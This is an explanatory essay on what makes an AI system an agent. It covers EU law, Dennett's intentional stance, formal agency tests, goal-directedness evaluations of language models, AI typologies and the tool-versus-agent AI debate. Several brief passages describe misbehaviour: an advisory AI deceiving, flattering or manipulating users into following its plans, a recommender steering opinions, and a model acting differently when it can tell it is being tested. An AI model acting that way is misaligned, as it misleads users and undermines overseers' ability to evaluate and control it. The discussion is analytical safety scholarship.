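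The main reply is that general rules apply anyway. In the EU, both versions of the expense software are AI systems under the Commission's reading. Data protection law also applies, since the software reads employees' names and travel plans. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists several other laws that may apply to providers of agents, including the Cyber Resilience Act and the revised Product Liability Directive. Whether these laws apply does not depend on how many agents the software contains. The OECD's paper and the European Data Protection Supervisor's description impose no duties of their own. The safe harbour is therefore mainly a risk in how legislators might write future rules, and has not been proven to exist in current ones.

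But a law can apply to an agent without requiring the precautions it needs. Under the AI Act, the strictest duties apply to systems that count as high-risk, which depends largely on their intended use. If paying expense claims is not a high-risk use, those duties won't apply, even if the software can move money freely. The transparency rules may require the company to tell employees that they are dealing with AI, but this would not limit the payments.

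Osmond and Jego also think that the Act is poorly suited to agents, because it relies on a system's intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse, while they say an agent's intermediate steps are inherently unforeseeable. This goes too far, because a developer may not be able to predict which emails the expense software will send but can easily foresee that software with a payment tool might pay the wrong amount. Osmond and Jego themselves blame excessive access to data on developers who failed to restrict it, which assumes that developers could have anticipated the problem.

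Their objection about responsibility is more persuasive. The Act distinguishes the provider, who develops a system, from the deployer, who uses it. Osmond and Jego describe a deployer who takes a freely available model, adds a loop and connects it to a live database. This deployer has built much of what makes the system an agent. A company that builds the whole scaffold can reasonably be treated as the provider of a new system, with a provider's duties, but this is less clear for a company that only switches on a payment tool in a product it bought.

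They also reject the Act's phrase "varying levels of autonomy", because they see the move from a single answer to a repeating loop as a change in kind. They are right that a system either runs in such a loop or doesn't. But autonomy within the loop still varies by degree, since the expense software might need approval for every payment, only for payments over €500, or for none. The phrase also broadens the Act's coverage, because a system can fall under the Act at any of these settings.

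A legislator could avoid counting agents by attaching the duty to what the software does. For example, a payment limit for any software that can pay claims without human approval would apply to both versions of the expense system and to the fixed chain of prompts, whether or not anyone calls that chain an agent.

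## Is being an agent a fact about a system or a way of describing it?

Most official definitions of an agent mention goals, which assumes that someone can examine a system and tell whether it has any. Philosophers disagree about whether a goal is something inside the system that controls its behaviour, or a description, such as "it wants to win", that people use because it helps them predict what the system will do. Since 2018, computer scientists have turned the second view into formal tests, which give different results even for a thermostat.

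### Dennett's intentional stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what something will do. The physical stance uses the laws of physics and the thing's physical make-up. The design stance uses what the thing was built to do, so anyone who sets an alarm clock for seven can predict when it will ring without opening it. The intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predicts that it will do whatever makes sense given them. Someone playing against a chess computer can't calculate what its circuits will do, but can assume that it wants to win and predict that it will move its queen out of danger.

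For Dennett, a system has beliefs and goals if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour well. People and chess computers qualify, but a lectern doesn't. *Dennett and the Intentional Stance* explains that the physical stance predicts the lectern's behaviour at least as well as the assumption that it wants to stay where it is.

The same text describes an objection about a Martian scientist who can predict everything a person does from physics alone. The Martian doesn't need the intentional stance to predict people, just as we don't need it to predict lecterns. A person would then have beliefs relative to us but not relative to the Martian. This seems wrong, because whether someone believes it is raining shouldn't depend on how clever the observer is.

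Dennett replies that the Martian would miss real patterns. Someone who wants to buy 500 shares could phone a broker, type an order or ask a colleague to buy them. The Martian could calculate every movement of the person's fingers and lips in each case. But without the idea of wanting to buy shares, it couldn't explain why such different movements all lead to the same purchase.

Dennett, in *Real Patterns*, compares such patterns to centres of gravity. A centre of gravity is only a point, not a physical part of an object, but Dennett considers it real because it is a good abstract object for science. He contrasts it with his "lost sock center", the centre of the smallest sphere around all the socks he has ever lost, which is just as well defined but useless.

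jbkjr (2021), in *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, sums up the position. There is no observer-independent fact about whether a system is an agent, but there is an objective fact about how well the intentional stance works on it for a given observer.

Some philosophers sympathetic to Dennett want a stricter account. Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, thinks much of what Dennett says is nearly right, but would remove the instrumentalism, the view that beliefs are only tools for prediction. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* would allow talk of thoughts and wants only when it unifies episodes that otherwise have little in common. The three ways of buying shares meet this condition, but a thermostat does not, because switching on the heating in a cold room is much the same episode every time.

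AI safety researchers have another reason to want more than successful prediction. Rohin Shah, commenting on jbkjr's post, mostly agreed but argued that the intentional stance is not enough for AI alignment, because the argument for AI risk depends on how a system will behave. A description can fit everything a system has done so far and still fail to predict what the system will do in new circumstances.

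### Comparing a goal with a mechanical rule

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, proposed a way to calculate which stance predicts a system better. They call a system a "device" when the observer describes it by a rule that turns inputs into outputs. The observer describes an agent by naming a goal and assuming that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it. The observer then works out how probable the system's recorded actions are under each kind of description. If both kinds start out equally likely, Bayes' rule, the standard way to update a probability on evidence, gives:

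P(agent | record) = *M*ₐ / (*M*ₐ + *M*ᵈ)

*M*ₐ is the probability of the recorded actions, averaged over the goals the observer considers. *M*ᵈ is the same average over the mechanical rules.

This example uses invented numbers and only one description of each kind. A robot that can move in four directions reaches its charger in five moves, taking the only shortest route. Three moves continue in the direction it was already going, and two are turns.

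1. The agent description is "it wants to reach the charger and makes the best move 90% of the time". This gives the record a probability of 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59.
2. The device description is "it keeps going the same way 90% of the time and otherwise picks one of the other three directions at random". This gives 0.9³ × (0.1/3)² ≈ 0.0008.
3. The probability that the robot is an agent is therefore 0.59 / (0.59 + 0.0008), or about 99.9%.

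If the charger had been straight ahead, both descriptions would have given 0.59, and the probability would have stayed at 50%.

A thermostat is about as easy to describe mechanically as it is to describe as an agent. "If the temperature is below the set value, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the temperature near the set value". Orseau and colleagues cite Dennett's view that a thermostat is the simplest artefact for which the intentional stance makes sense. A falling stone is easier to describe mechanically, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path curves. The network that chooses moves in AlphaGo is easier to describe as an agent, because "it wants to win at Go" is short, while a mechanical description would be a huge list of numbers.

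Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a simulated object moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. The agent descriptions had four possible goals, one for each balloon. The device descriptions were rules that set the object's next move based on what was in front of it and which way it had last moved. Even with only these two inputs, over 100 trillion rules are possible. In the table, a lower score means a better prediction, and each point of difference multiplies the odds in favour of the lower-scoring description by about 2.7.

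| What the object did | Device score | Agent score | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Went in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Almost 0 |
| Went straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 0.999 |
| Reached the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 were enough | 83.53 | 72.04 | Almost 1 |
| Turned whenever it met a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Almost 0 |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

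The object that took a long detour was still classified as an agent, because the blue balloon was hard to reach by following a simple rule. In another trial, the object headed for one balloon and then changed course towards another. The device score was 64.49. The agent score was 92.14 if the descriptions allowed only one goal per journey, but 30.30 if they allowed the goal to change. A lower score means a better fit, so whether the same movements looked like those of a device or an agent depended on which descriptions the observer had included.

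Orseau and colleagues accept this, and call the probability subjective because it depends on the observer's assumptions and background knowledge. They also show that a rich enough language for describing devices blurs the distinction between devices and agents. If a mechanical rule can be any computer program, it can be one that works out the best action for a goal. The observer can then describe any agent as a device by adding that program, which makes the description longer only by the program's length.

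### Changing what actions do

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe might look as if it were trying to stop the water. The paper defines agents as systems that would adapt their policy, the rule by which they choose actions, if their actions affected the world differently. The rock doesn't meet this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit does, because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

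Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but the ground is icy, and a quarter of the time it slips in the opposite direction. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so a mouse that chooses right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1).

To test whether the mouse is an agent, a researcher lists the variables: the mouse's choice, its final position and whether it gets the cheese. Each variable also has a mechanism that determines its value. For the choice, this is the mouse's decision rule. For the position, it is how slippery the ice is, and for getting the cheese, it is where the cheese tends to be. The researcher then does four things:

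1. Change one mechanism, hold the others fixed, and let the mouse learn about the change over repeated trials. For example, put the cheese mostly on the left.
2. See whether the decision rule changes. If the mouse starts going left, draw an arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the decision rule. The mouse should also change direction if the ice starts to reverse most of its steps, so the ice gets an arrow too.
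3. Find out what the mouse wants for its own sake. If its position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, it stops responding to changes in the ice, so position was only a means. Getting the cheese leads to nothing further in the model, and the mouse still responds to where the cheese is, so cheese is the goal.
4. Disconnect the mouse's choice from everything it affects. If the mouse then stops responding to where the cheese is, it had been choosing for the sake of the result, and the choice counts as a decision.

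Kenton and colleagues prove that, under five assumptions, this procedure correctly identifies the agents in a model. One assumption is that agents always choose the best action available and respond appropriately to every change. Real systems make mistakes, so a system that fails to adapt may still be an agent that is incompetent or badly informed.

Kenton and colleagues apply the definition to a thermostat by imagining that someone changes the heater so that it cools the room. The installed thermostat still switches the heater on when the room is cold, which makes the room colder. Because the thermostat doesn't adapt, it isn't an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would probably have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and the process that created it are together an agent. Franklin and Graesser counted the thermostat alone as an agent because its actions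 affect what it senses later, which is true even when those actions make the room colder.

The conclusion is similar for a system trained by reinforcement learning. After training, its policy usually stays fixed, so it won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects. The training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment, so the process is an agent, but the finished policy generally isn't. Kenton and colleagues consider this an insight, because simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them. It is less helpful to someone deciding what precautions to take with a robot whose training ended long ago.

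A language model's parameters usually stay fixed after training too, but it can adapt to what it reads. If a coding system reads in its instructions that the copy command now deletes files, it may choose another command without retraining. Kenton and colleagues note that people can also learn about such changes through language. A language-model system might therefore pass the test on its own, at least for changes that someone can describe to it.

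The test can also reveal mistakes in a safety argument. Researchers had proposed rewarding a content-recommendation system for the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions, so that the system would have no reason to change them. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers often build such models from past users' clicks. If people start to react differently to recommendations, the predicted clicks change, and so does the policy the system learns. The system could then still be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

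### A score for goal-directedness

Kenton and colleagues' test gives only a yes or no answer. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a score called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how much better one can predict a system's actions by assuming it has a particular goal than by guessing at random.

In their example, the cheese is equally likely to be on the left or the right. The mouse can see where it is, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The calculation has five steps:

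1. Assign a utility, a number for how good an outcome is: +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
2. Build a model of a mouse that pursues this utility imperfectly. In situation *s*, it takes action *d* with a probability proportional to exp(β · E[*U* | *d*, *s*]), where E[*U* | *d*, *s*] is the utility it can expect. If β is 0, the model moves at random. The higher β is, the more reliably it goes for the cheese.
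3. Find the β that best predicts the real mouse. Here it is ln 2 ≈ 0.69, which makes the model go towards the cheese 80% of the time.
4. Calculate the average logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the real mouse's moves: 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50.
5. Subtract the same average for a random guess, ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69.

The score is 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. For a series of decisions in the standard setting of reinforcement learning, the formula is:

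MEG(π) = max over β of E_π [ Σ ( log π_β(*d*ₜ | *s*ₜ) − log(1/*n*ₜ) ) ]

Here π is the system's actual policy, π_β is the model's policy, and *n*ₜ is the number of options at step *t*. The score is a sum over decisions, so longer tasks with more options allow higher scores. A system scores 0 for any goal it cannot affect. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could mark such cases.

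The same arithmetic applies to a thermostat. Suppose the room is equally often too cold and too warm, and the thermostat always makes the right choice about heating. It gets the maximum score, 0.69 per choice, for the goal of keeping the room near the set temperature. A thermostat stuck on "heat" would be right only half the time and score 0 for that goal, but it would score 0.69 for the goal of making the room as warm as possible.

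MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in a simulated 4-by-10 grid with a cliff along one side. As they made the agent's moves more random, its score for the task's official goal fell from 2.4 to almost 0. For agents that performed the task as well as possible, the score fell from 37.8 to 16.8 when the researchers enlarged the target from one square to three. Reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence of goal-directedness, because more policies reach it by accident.

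To calculate the score, a researcher needs:

- the system's policy, or a record of what it observed and did at each decision;
- the options it had each time;
- a goal, or a set of possible goals to search through;
- a way to run other policies in the same environment.

Because of the last requirement, recordings of a system's behaviour are not enough. The researcher also has to know which goals to look for, since a system that strongly pursues a goal nobody thought to measure can score low. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that a lack of evidence for a goal does not show that the system has none.

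The score describes behaviour only in the conditions tested, which is the weakness Shah raised. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if one different move at the start takes them to different parts of the environment. MacDermott and colleagues suggest measuring behaviour under changed conditions, as Kenton and colleagues do, to separate true goals from goals that only fit what the system has done so far.

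They also criticise the earlier test because it requires the researcher to label some variables as mechanisms. The same mouse counts as an agent if the causal model includes these labels but not if it omits them.

### Does the verdict depend on the frame?

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that this dependence is unavoidable. They define agency as a system's capacity to steer outcomes towards a goal, and adopt four conditions for it, based largely on a 2009 definition by the philosopher Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on something the observer has to choose.

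- **A boundary.** A person with a stick can count as one system or as a person holding an object. The boundary around a learning program can include its whole neural network or only the last few layers.
- **Being the source of its actions.** A bird flaps its wings, while a wrecking ball knocks down a wall. But as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, their test can find different decisions and goals depending on which variables the researcher includes.
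- **A goal.** A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could have the goal of setting it to 20°. A rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. The observer needs some principle for excluding silly goals.
- **Adapting to its inputs.** A fixed policy produces different actions in different situations, but always the same action in the same situation. The observer has to decide whether this counts as adapting.

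Abel and colleagues call these choices together a "reference frame". The tests above show how much the frame matters for a thermostat.

| Test | Verdict on the thermostat | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues | About equally well described as an agent or a device | The goals and mechanical rules that the observer considers |
| Kenton and colleagues | Not an agent alone, but an agent together with the process that created it | Where the observer draws the boundary |
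| MacDermott and colleagues | The maximum score for keeping the set temperature, in the illustration | The goal that the observer tests for |

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They have not yet defined a frame mathematically or proved their claim, and they leave open how people should choose a frame. They therefore go too far in calling the choice "arbitrary". An observer has to choose a boundary and a list of goals, but some choices are better than others. If we say that a rock wants to convince people it is a rock, we can't predict anything that we couldn't already predict from physics. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive power might be a good way to choose, which would be a return to Dennett's criterion.

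*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. It criticises MacDermott and colleagues' definition on conceptual and technical grounds, and argues that looking for goals inside a model does not solve this, because researchers still have to decide which internal states count as goals. It proposes studying how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations of many interacting agents.

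*A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) takes the opposite view, that agency depends on how a system itself initiates its actions. It objects that the intentional stance leaves this mechanism out and that its results depend on how much agency the observer assumes. It proposes that a system viewed as a whole can follow its own laws, which let it determine what it does. If researchers could find such laws in real systems, there would be a fact about which systems are agents. But they would still face the boundary problem, because they would have to decide which parts to view as a whole.

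### What remains of the formal tests

A property can depend on a frame of reference and still be objective. A passenger walking along a train has one speed relative to the train and another relative to the ground, and anyone can measure both. Physicists also have a formula for converting one speed into the other. Abel and colleagues offer no such formula for agency, so knowing whether a system is an agent in one frame may be of little help in working out whether it is one in another.

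Within a frame, test results are still facts. Given the same goal, options and environment, any two researchers should get the same score for the mouse. They can also compare two systems, as long as they use the same frame for both. Some underlying observations don't depend on how anyone defines an agent. An ordinary thermostat will keep switching on a heater that has started to cool the room, whether or not people call the thermostat an agent.

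No single verdict on whether a system is an agent holds for all purposes. Someone who reports a verdict should therefore say where they drew the boundary and which goals they tested for. They should also try other reasonable choices, because a verdict is more convincing if it doesn't change when, for example, they add a variable. The purpose can narrow the choice. An investigator worried that a recommendation system changes people's opinions should include those opinions among the variables.

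### Trying the ideas on language models

Most philosophers who reject Dennett's approach hold that beliefs and desires are more than useful descriptions. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies several of their theories to language agents, which combine a language model with software and use ordinary sentences to represent what they know and want. It concludes that such systems can have beliefs and desires according to a wide range of theories. Psychofunctionalism may be an exception, because language agents differ so much from humans in their internal workings. The disagreement between Dennett and his critics may therefore matter less for language agents than for thermostats.

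In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested something close to Dennett's criterion. They inferred a belief that a model might hold and examined how well it predicted the model's outputs. They found that beliefs are a useful way to describe highly capable models, and that predictability generally increased with capability. They also studied how far models follow decision rules or payoffs they were given. Because this is different from models having goals of their own, the results support describing models as having beliefs more than describing them as having goals.

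*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) tested whether models make full use of their abilities. A model that fails a task may lack the ability or may not be fully using it, so the researchers compared each model's performance with what its abilities should allow, on four main tasks that required it to combine several abilities. For example, if a model's abilities suggest it should complete 80 of 100 tasks but it completes only 60, the researchers would take the gap as a sign that it is not fully goal-directed. They found that most of the models they tested, which came from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, were not fully goal-directed. But combining abilities may itself be an ability, in which case part of the gap shows a lack of ability.

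*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examined both an agent's behaviour and its model's internal activity. The researchers first tested what the agent could do, then changed its environment and gave it tasks with several goals. Changes that kept a task equally difficult did not disrupt its behaviour, and it coped with goals that were only steps towards another goal. But harder tasks and irrelevant cues that looked like goals did affect it, so an observer who knew only its assigned goal would mispredict some of its actions. The researchers also used probes, small programs trained to read a model's internal activity, to look for information about the goal before and after the model reasoned. Finding such information wouldn't by itself prove that the model uses it to choose its actions.

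*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that it can be much harder to attribute beliefs to language models than to people or animals. A change in the context can easily alter what a model appears to believe, and models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If a model says something false after reading a story about a dishonest salesman, it may be deceiving the user or just continuing the story.

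One response is to include the instructions in the description of the system. MacDermott and colleagues make a similar point about agents that receive their goals as instructions. Such an agent may fetch cheese in one trial and avoid it in the next, and its behaviour looks aimless until the observer takes the instructions into account. Including them makes the behaviour easier to predict, but the goal then belongs to the model and its instructions together, and the model alone may have no stable goal.

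### Systems that the tests cannot yet handle

Orseau and colleagues tested their method only on small grids, as did MacDermott and colleagues, and Kenton and colleagues worked through theoretical examples. A coding system with terminal access is much more complicated, because it can write almost any text at each step and there are far too many possible goals to list. MacDermott and colleagues warn that their score may take too much computing power to calculate in such large settings. Measuring a model's goal-directedness towards its own text would avoid the need to list outside goals, but they say this would reveal little. Any policy that always gives the same output for the same input gets the maximum score for the goal of producing exactly that output.

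Researchers can run a coding system many times on disposable copies of a project and change what its commands do to see whether it adapts. They can't run these experiments on a company's live database or customers. The coding system may also behave differently on a copy than on the live version, especially if the model can distinguish the two.

A chat-only language model is harder to test for goals that involve its users, because it affects the world only through what people do after reading its answers. To find out whether it is trying to change someone's opinion, a researcher would need to know how the same person would have responded to different answers. Nobody can have the same conversation twice without remembering the first, so the researcher would have to compare groups of similar people or use a simulated user, whose reactions may not match a real person's.

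## What kinds of AI system are not agents, and do they stay that way?

A medical image classifier is an agent only by very broad definitions such as Russell and Norvig's. It takes in a scan, gives an estimate and stops. But if a hospital connects it to software that orders further scans and books appointments based on the estimate, the combined system acts on the world, even though the classifier is unchanged. Researchers have made several lists that include AI systems that are not agents. Since 2012 they have also argued about whether a very capable AI could remain a tool that only advises people, or whether developers and users would eventually turn it into an agent.

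### The ten artefacts

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues list nine kinds of AI artefact besides the agent. They used a procedure based on the Delphi method, in which experts propose answers and revise them over repeated rounds. They started from AI textbooks and the characteristics of different systems, then clustered their proposals into ten kinds, including the agent.

| Artefact | What it does | Interface | Examples |
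|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | Perceives a physical or virtual environment and acts on it, sometimes receiving rewards | Sensors and actuators | Self-driving car, robotic cleaner, video-game character |
| Estimator | Turns an input into an estimated or extrapolated output | Digital objects, such as images | Medical diagnostic model, face recogniser, oracle |
| Provider | Waits for requests in a set format and returns solutions | Commands and objects | Translation service, voice-processing system |
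| Dialoguer | Converses to gather information, explain things or change someone's behaviour | Language | Virtual tutor, sales chatbot, healthcare assistant |
| Creator | Makes new things that follow patterns, constraints or examples | Specifications, examples or both | Face generator, program that writes personalised email replies |
| Extractor | Searches a store of knowledge and retrieves items from it | Conditions and objects | Web search engine, expert system |
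| Organism | Exploits its environment or other systems to live, change and reproduce | Resources | Intelligent computer virus, artificial life |
| Optimiser | Finds the best combination of elements or settings within given constraints | Constraints and objects | Train scheduler, theorem prover |
| Swarm | Behaves as the coordination of independent units that cooperate or compete | Sensors, actuators and communication | Drone swarm, robotic warehouse |
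| Extender | Regularly adds to another system's abilities or compensates for missing ones | Commands, sensors and responses | Memory assistant for people with dementia, brain implant |

An artefact's interface, dynamics and location describe how it connects to its surroundings. Its dynamics are functional if it turns an input into an output, and interactive if it keeps exchanging inputs and outputs with its environment. Location describes whether the connection is centralised in one unit, distributed across several units, or coupled to another system.

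Agents and swarms are both interactive, but an agent is centralised and a swarm is distributed. An estimator is described as a mapping from inputs to outputs, which suggests that it is functional, because a diagnostic model doesn't need information about what happened after its last answer. An extender can be described as coupled, since a brain implant is of little use apart from the person who has it.

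The scheme works well for simple cases. A medical image classifier is an estimator, a chat-only language model is a dialoguer, and a drone fleet is a swarm. A driver-assistance system is an extender, and a coding system with terminal access is an agent. A thermostat is also an agent, because the scheme's description of an agent requires only perception and action.

The kinds have also persisted as techniques changed. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues counted mentions of them in an archive of about 111,000 documents from 1970 to 2017. Extractors, which include expert systems, became very popular in research around 1990, and agents overtook them within about a decade. Researchers have been building creators since the early days of the field, although some people in the 2010s thought that generative adversarial networks, a technique for producing realistic images, had introduced a new kind of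 AI.

The Delphi procedure shows that one group of researchers could agree on a list, but not that other people would use the list the same way. To find out, someone could give several people the same products and descriptions and measure how often they chose the same kind.

### One product that fits several kinds

ChatGPT would be a difficult product for such a test. Suppose someone uses it to organise a conference. It is an estimator when it classifies last year's visitor comments as positive or negative, an extractor when it finds the cancellation terms in the venue's contract, and a creator when it writes the invitations. It is an optimiser when it looks for a timetable in which no speaker has two sessions at once, and an agent when it books the hotel rooms through a website. It is a dialoguer throughout, and it could become an extender for someone who relies on it every day to remember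 names and appointments.

The kinds overlap partly because they are defined by different features. "Optimiser" and "extractor" describe the job a system does, "provider" describes how it receives requests, and "extender" describes its relationship with a user. A translation service can therefore be both a provider, because it waits for requests, and an estimator, because of what it does with them.

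Hernández-Orallo and colleagues describe every artefact as a system, but for ChatGPT they classify its uses. This difference hardly mattered when most programs did one job. Anyone who knew that a system was a face recogniser, for example, also knew its use. A general-purpose language model has many uses, so knowing what the system is no longer tells you how it is being used.

However, a system's configuration limits how it can be used. A chat-only model cannot book a hotel room, whatever the user asks. An organisation could therefore record both the kinds of AI that a system's tools and permissions allow it to be and the kinds that people actually use it as.

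### A typology for public administration

Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, developed a shorter list for researchers who study AI in government. They separate two kinds of system only if the technical difference between them affects a public value. The values they consider are transparency, explainability, non-discrimination, accountability and the state's capacity to deploy and manage AI. This gives five types:

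- **Hand-coded:** people write the decision rules. Florida's ACCESS system, for example, uses such rules to determine who is eligible for benefits.
- **Glass-box:** the system learns its rules from data, but experts can inspect them. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania scores a family's risk of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. It uses a statistical formula whose weights auditors can read.
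- **Black-box:** even experts cannot meaningfully inspect the learned rules. Amazon abandoned a system of this type for screening job applications because it penalised references to women's colleges and sports.
- **General-purpose:** developers train a model on a broad task, such as predicting the next word, and others adapt it. New York City's MyCity chatbot used such models, and wrongly told employers that they could take a share of their workers' tips.
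- **Agentic:** the system pursues complex goals, acts autonomously and affects its environment. Rystrøm and colleagues give Estonia's Bürokratt as an early example. It began as a hand-coded chatbot, and its developers are adding a language model that can look up information across government databases.

The first three types mostly describe techniques. Suppose a council wants to estimate which families need a visit from a social worker. It could use rules written by its staff, a simple statistical formula or a neural network. Rystrøm and colleagues would class these as three different types, but Hernández-Orallo and colleagues would class them all as estimators. Conversely, a language model that tutors, writes and searches is a dialoguer, a creator and an extractor, but belongs to one type in the public-administration list.

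The choice of types suits its purpose. A parent who wants to challenge a risk score needs to know whether anyone can inspect the rule behind it, and learning that the program is an estimator would not help. Rystrøm and colleagues examined 91 papers on AI in government and found that many did not specify which type of system they studied. Some opened with the dangers of one type and then studied another, or drew conclusions about AI in general from a single type.

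The agentic type is less well defined. Rystrøm and colleagues call it a subset of general-purpose systems, but one of their examples is a self-driving car, whose software may have been built only for driving. They also say that developers "usually" make agentic systems by adding to general-purpose ones, so there may be exceptions. The typology can also understate what a simple program does. A hand-coded program that automatically stops people's benefits acts on the world, but its type does not reflect this.

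For Rystrøm and colleagues, the move to agentic systems changes what officials have to oversee. Officials can check a chatbot's answers one at a time, but when a system takes a series of actions, someone who can step in has to monitor it while it runs. General-purpose systems are mainly reactive, and they become agentic once they act proactively over time. A ministry could therefore approve a chatbot as a general-purpose system and later make it agentic by connecting it to case files and payments. Unless the ministry repeats its assessment, its approval will still be based on the chatbot as it was before those connections.

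### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

An older division concerns superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that greatly outperforms people at almost everything. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished four roles such a system could have. An oracle answers questions. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign has an open-ended mandate to act in the world, possibly for a very long time. A tool resembles ordinary software and is not an agent.

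Suppose a city wants to reduce traffic jams. An oracle could tell the city, when asked, which junctions cause the most delay. A genie could retime the traffic lights when told to, and then stop. A sovereign could manage the city's traffic indefinitely, deciding for itself what to change. A tool could calculate how traffic would flow under each timetable and display the results.

The oracle and the tool may look the same from outside because both only provide information, but they differ in how they produce it. An oracle could be an agent whose goal is to answer questions, and it might then have a reason to influence the person asking. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues list the oracle as an estimator, which assumes that it has no such goal.

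A system that only answers questions can take several forms. In *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* (2019), Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues distinguished systems that respond only after the other side has finished from systems that can send information at any time. They warned that restricting a system's inputs and outputs may make it look safer than it is. Their example is an automated philosopher that receives no input but still produces convincing arguments for suicide.

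Bostrom was also doubtful about tools. If a program searches for any plan that meets a stated criterion, a powerful enough search could find one that meets it in a way nobody intended. The search might also start to involve the kind of planning that makes agents dangerous. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues similarly suggest that estimators, dialoguers, providers and extenders might learn to go beyond their original constraints.

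### Karnofsky's case for tools

The best-known case for tool AI came from Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) criticised the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI, partly because he thought it had neglected the distinction between tools and agents.

Karnofsky's example of an AI system that is not an agent was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could. It compares possible routes and displays a good one, which the driver can follow, change or ignore. He argued that Google Maps has no "utility", a single quantity to maximise, and so has no reason to trick the driver.

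He thought a much more general AI could work in a similar way. Both a tool and an agent could start with the same three steps:

1. Take a goal, such as a short journey.
2. Use the available data to predict what each possible action would lead to.
3. Score the actions by how well they would achieve the goal.

An agent then carries out the action with the highest score. A tool displays the action, its expected results and some alternatives, and a person decides what to do. Karnofsky's example was IBM's Watson, which answered questions aloud on the television quiz show *Jeopardy!* but could instead have displayed its best candidate answers with their scores.

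Karnofsky associated oracles with the idea of a dangerous agent locked in a box, and considered tools different because they would have no drive to get out. Some of his critics replied that he had misunderstood the term "oracle", since an oracle's goal would be to answer questions. The difference between a tool and a boxed agent matters because the agent is safe only as long as the box holds, while a system without goals might not need a box.

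Luke Muehlhauser, then the Institute's executive director, read a draft of the post. According to Karnofsky, Muehlhauser thought that the argument about tools was wrong, but that the Institute had not yet answered it clearly in writing.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Institute, answered the argument about a month later in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012). He called the proposed system a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle" and argued that it would leave much of the safety problem unsolved.

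One difficulty is deciding what to display. A driver mainly wants to know how long a route will take. A plan to reorganise a country's hospitals could have millions of consequences, too many for anyone to read through. The system would have to pick out the ones people care about, such as a ward that would close or a drug that would run out. That requires a good account of human values, and giving an agent the right goals is hard because it requires one too.

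Another difficulty is that a system that can only put words on a screen could still manipulate people, depending on how it chooses its advice. If it picks the display that leads to the best result by its own measure, a false statement could score higher than a true one because it might be more likely to make the user follow the plan. If it picks the display that makes users happiest, it may flatter them.

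Karnofsky replied that software developers had often solved this kind of display problem. Google Maps, for example, does not work through a route as a person would, but its users understand the result. Yudkowsky answered that Google Maps is far simpler than a human brain. He said it would be much harder to explain a particular prediction made by the 107 combined algorithms that won the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings.

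Language models have made displays easier to produce, since they can summarise a plan in ordinary words and answer questions about it, but Yudkowsky's objection still applies. Rystrøm and colleagues note that a model's explanation may not reflect why it made a decision, and that persuasive wording can make people trust it too much. A person who approves a plan after reading a convincing but inaccurate summary has little real control over it.

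### Why tools might become agents

The writer Gwern Branwen (2016) argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that even if developers could build a safe tool, they might not keep it as one. He starts with tools such as a system that predicts which chemical compounds would make useful drugs, leaving doctors to run the trials. He then argues that agents have two advantages over tools.

The first reason is economic. An agent can act without waiting for a person, so it can do more work at lower cost. A trading program that asked for approval before each purchase would lose to one that didn't, because prices change in a fraction of a second. Companies that use agents would outcompete companies that use only tools.

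The second advantage is that agents can learn better. An agent can choose which data to collect, which calculations to run, and when to consult a database or another program. These choices are also actions, so methods that teach a system to act can make it more intelligent.

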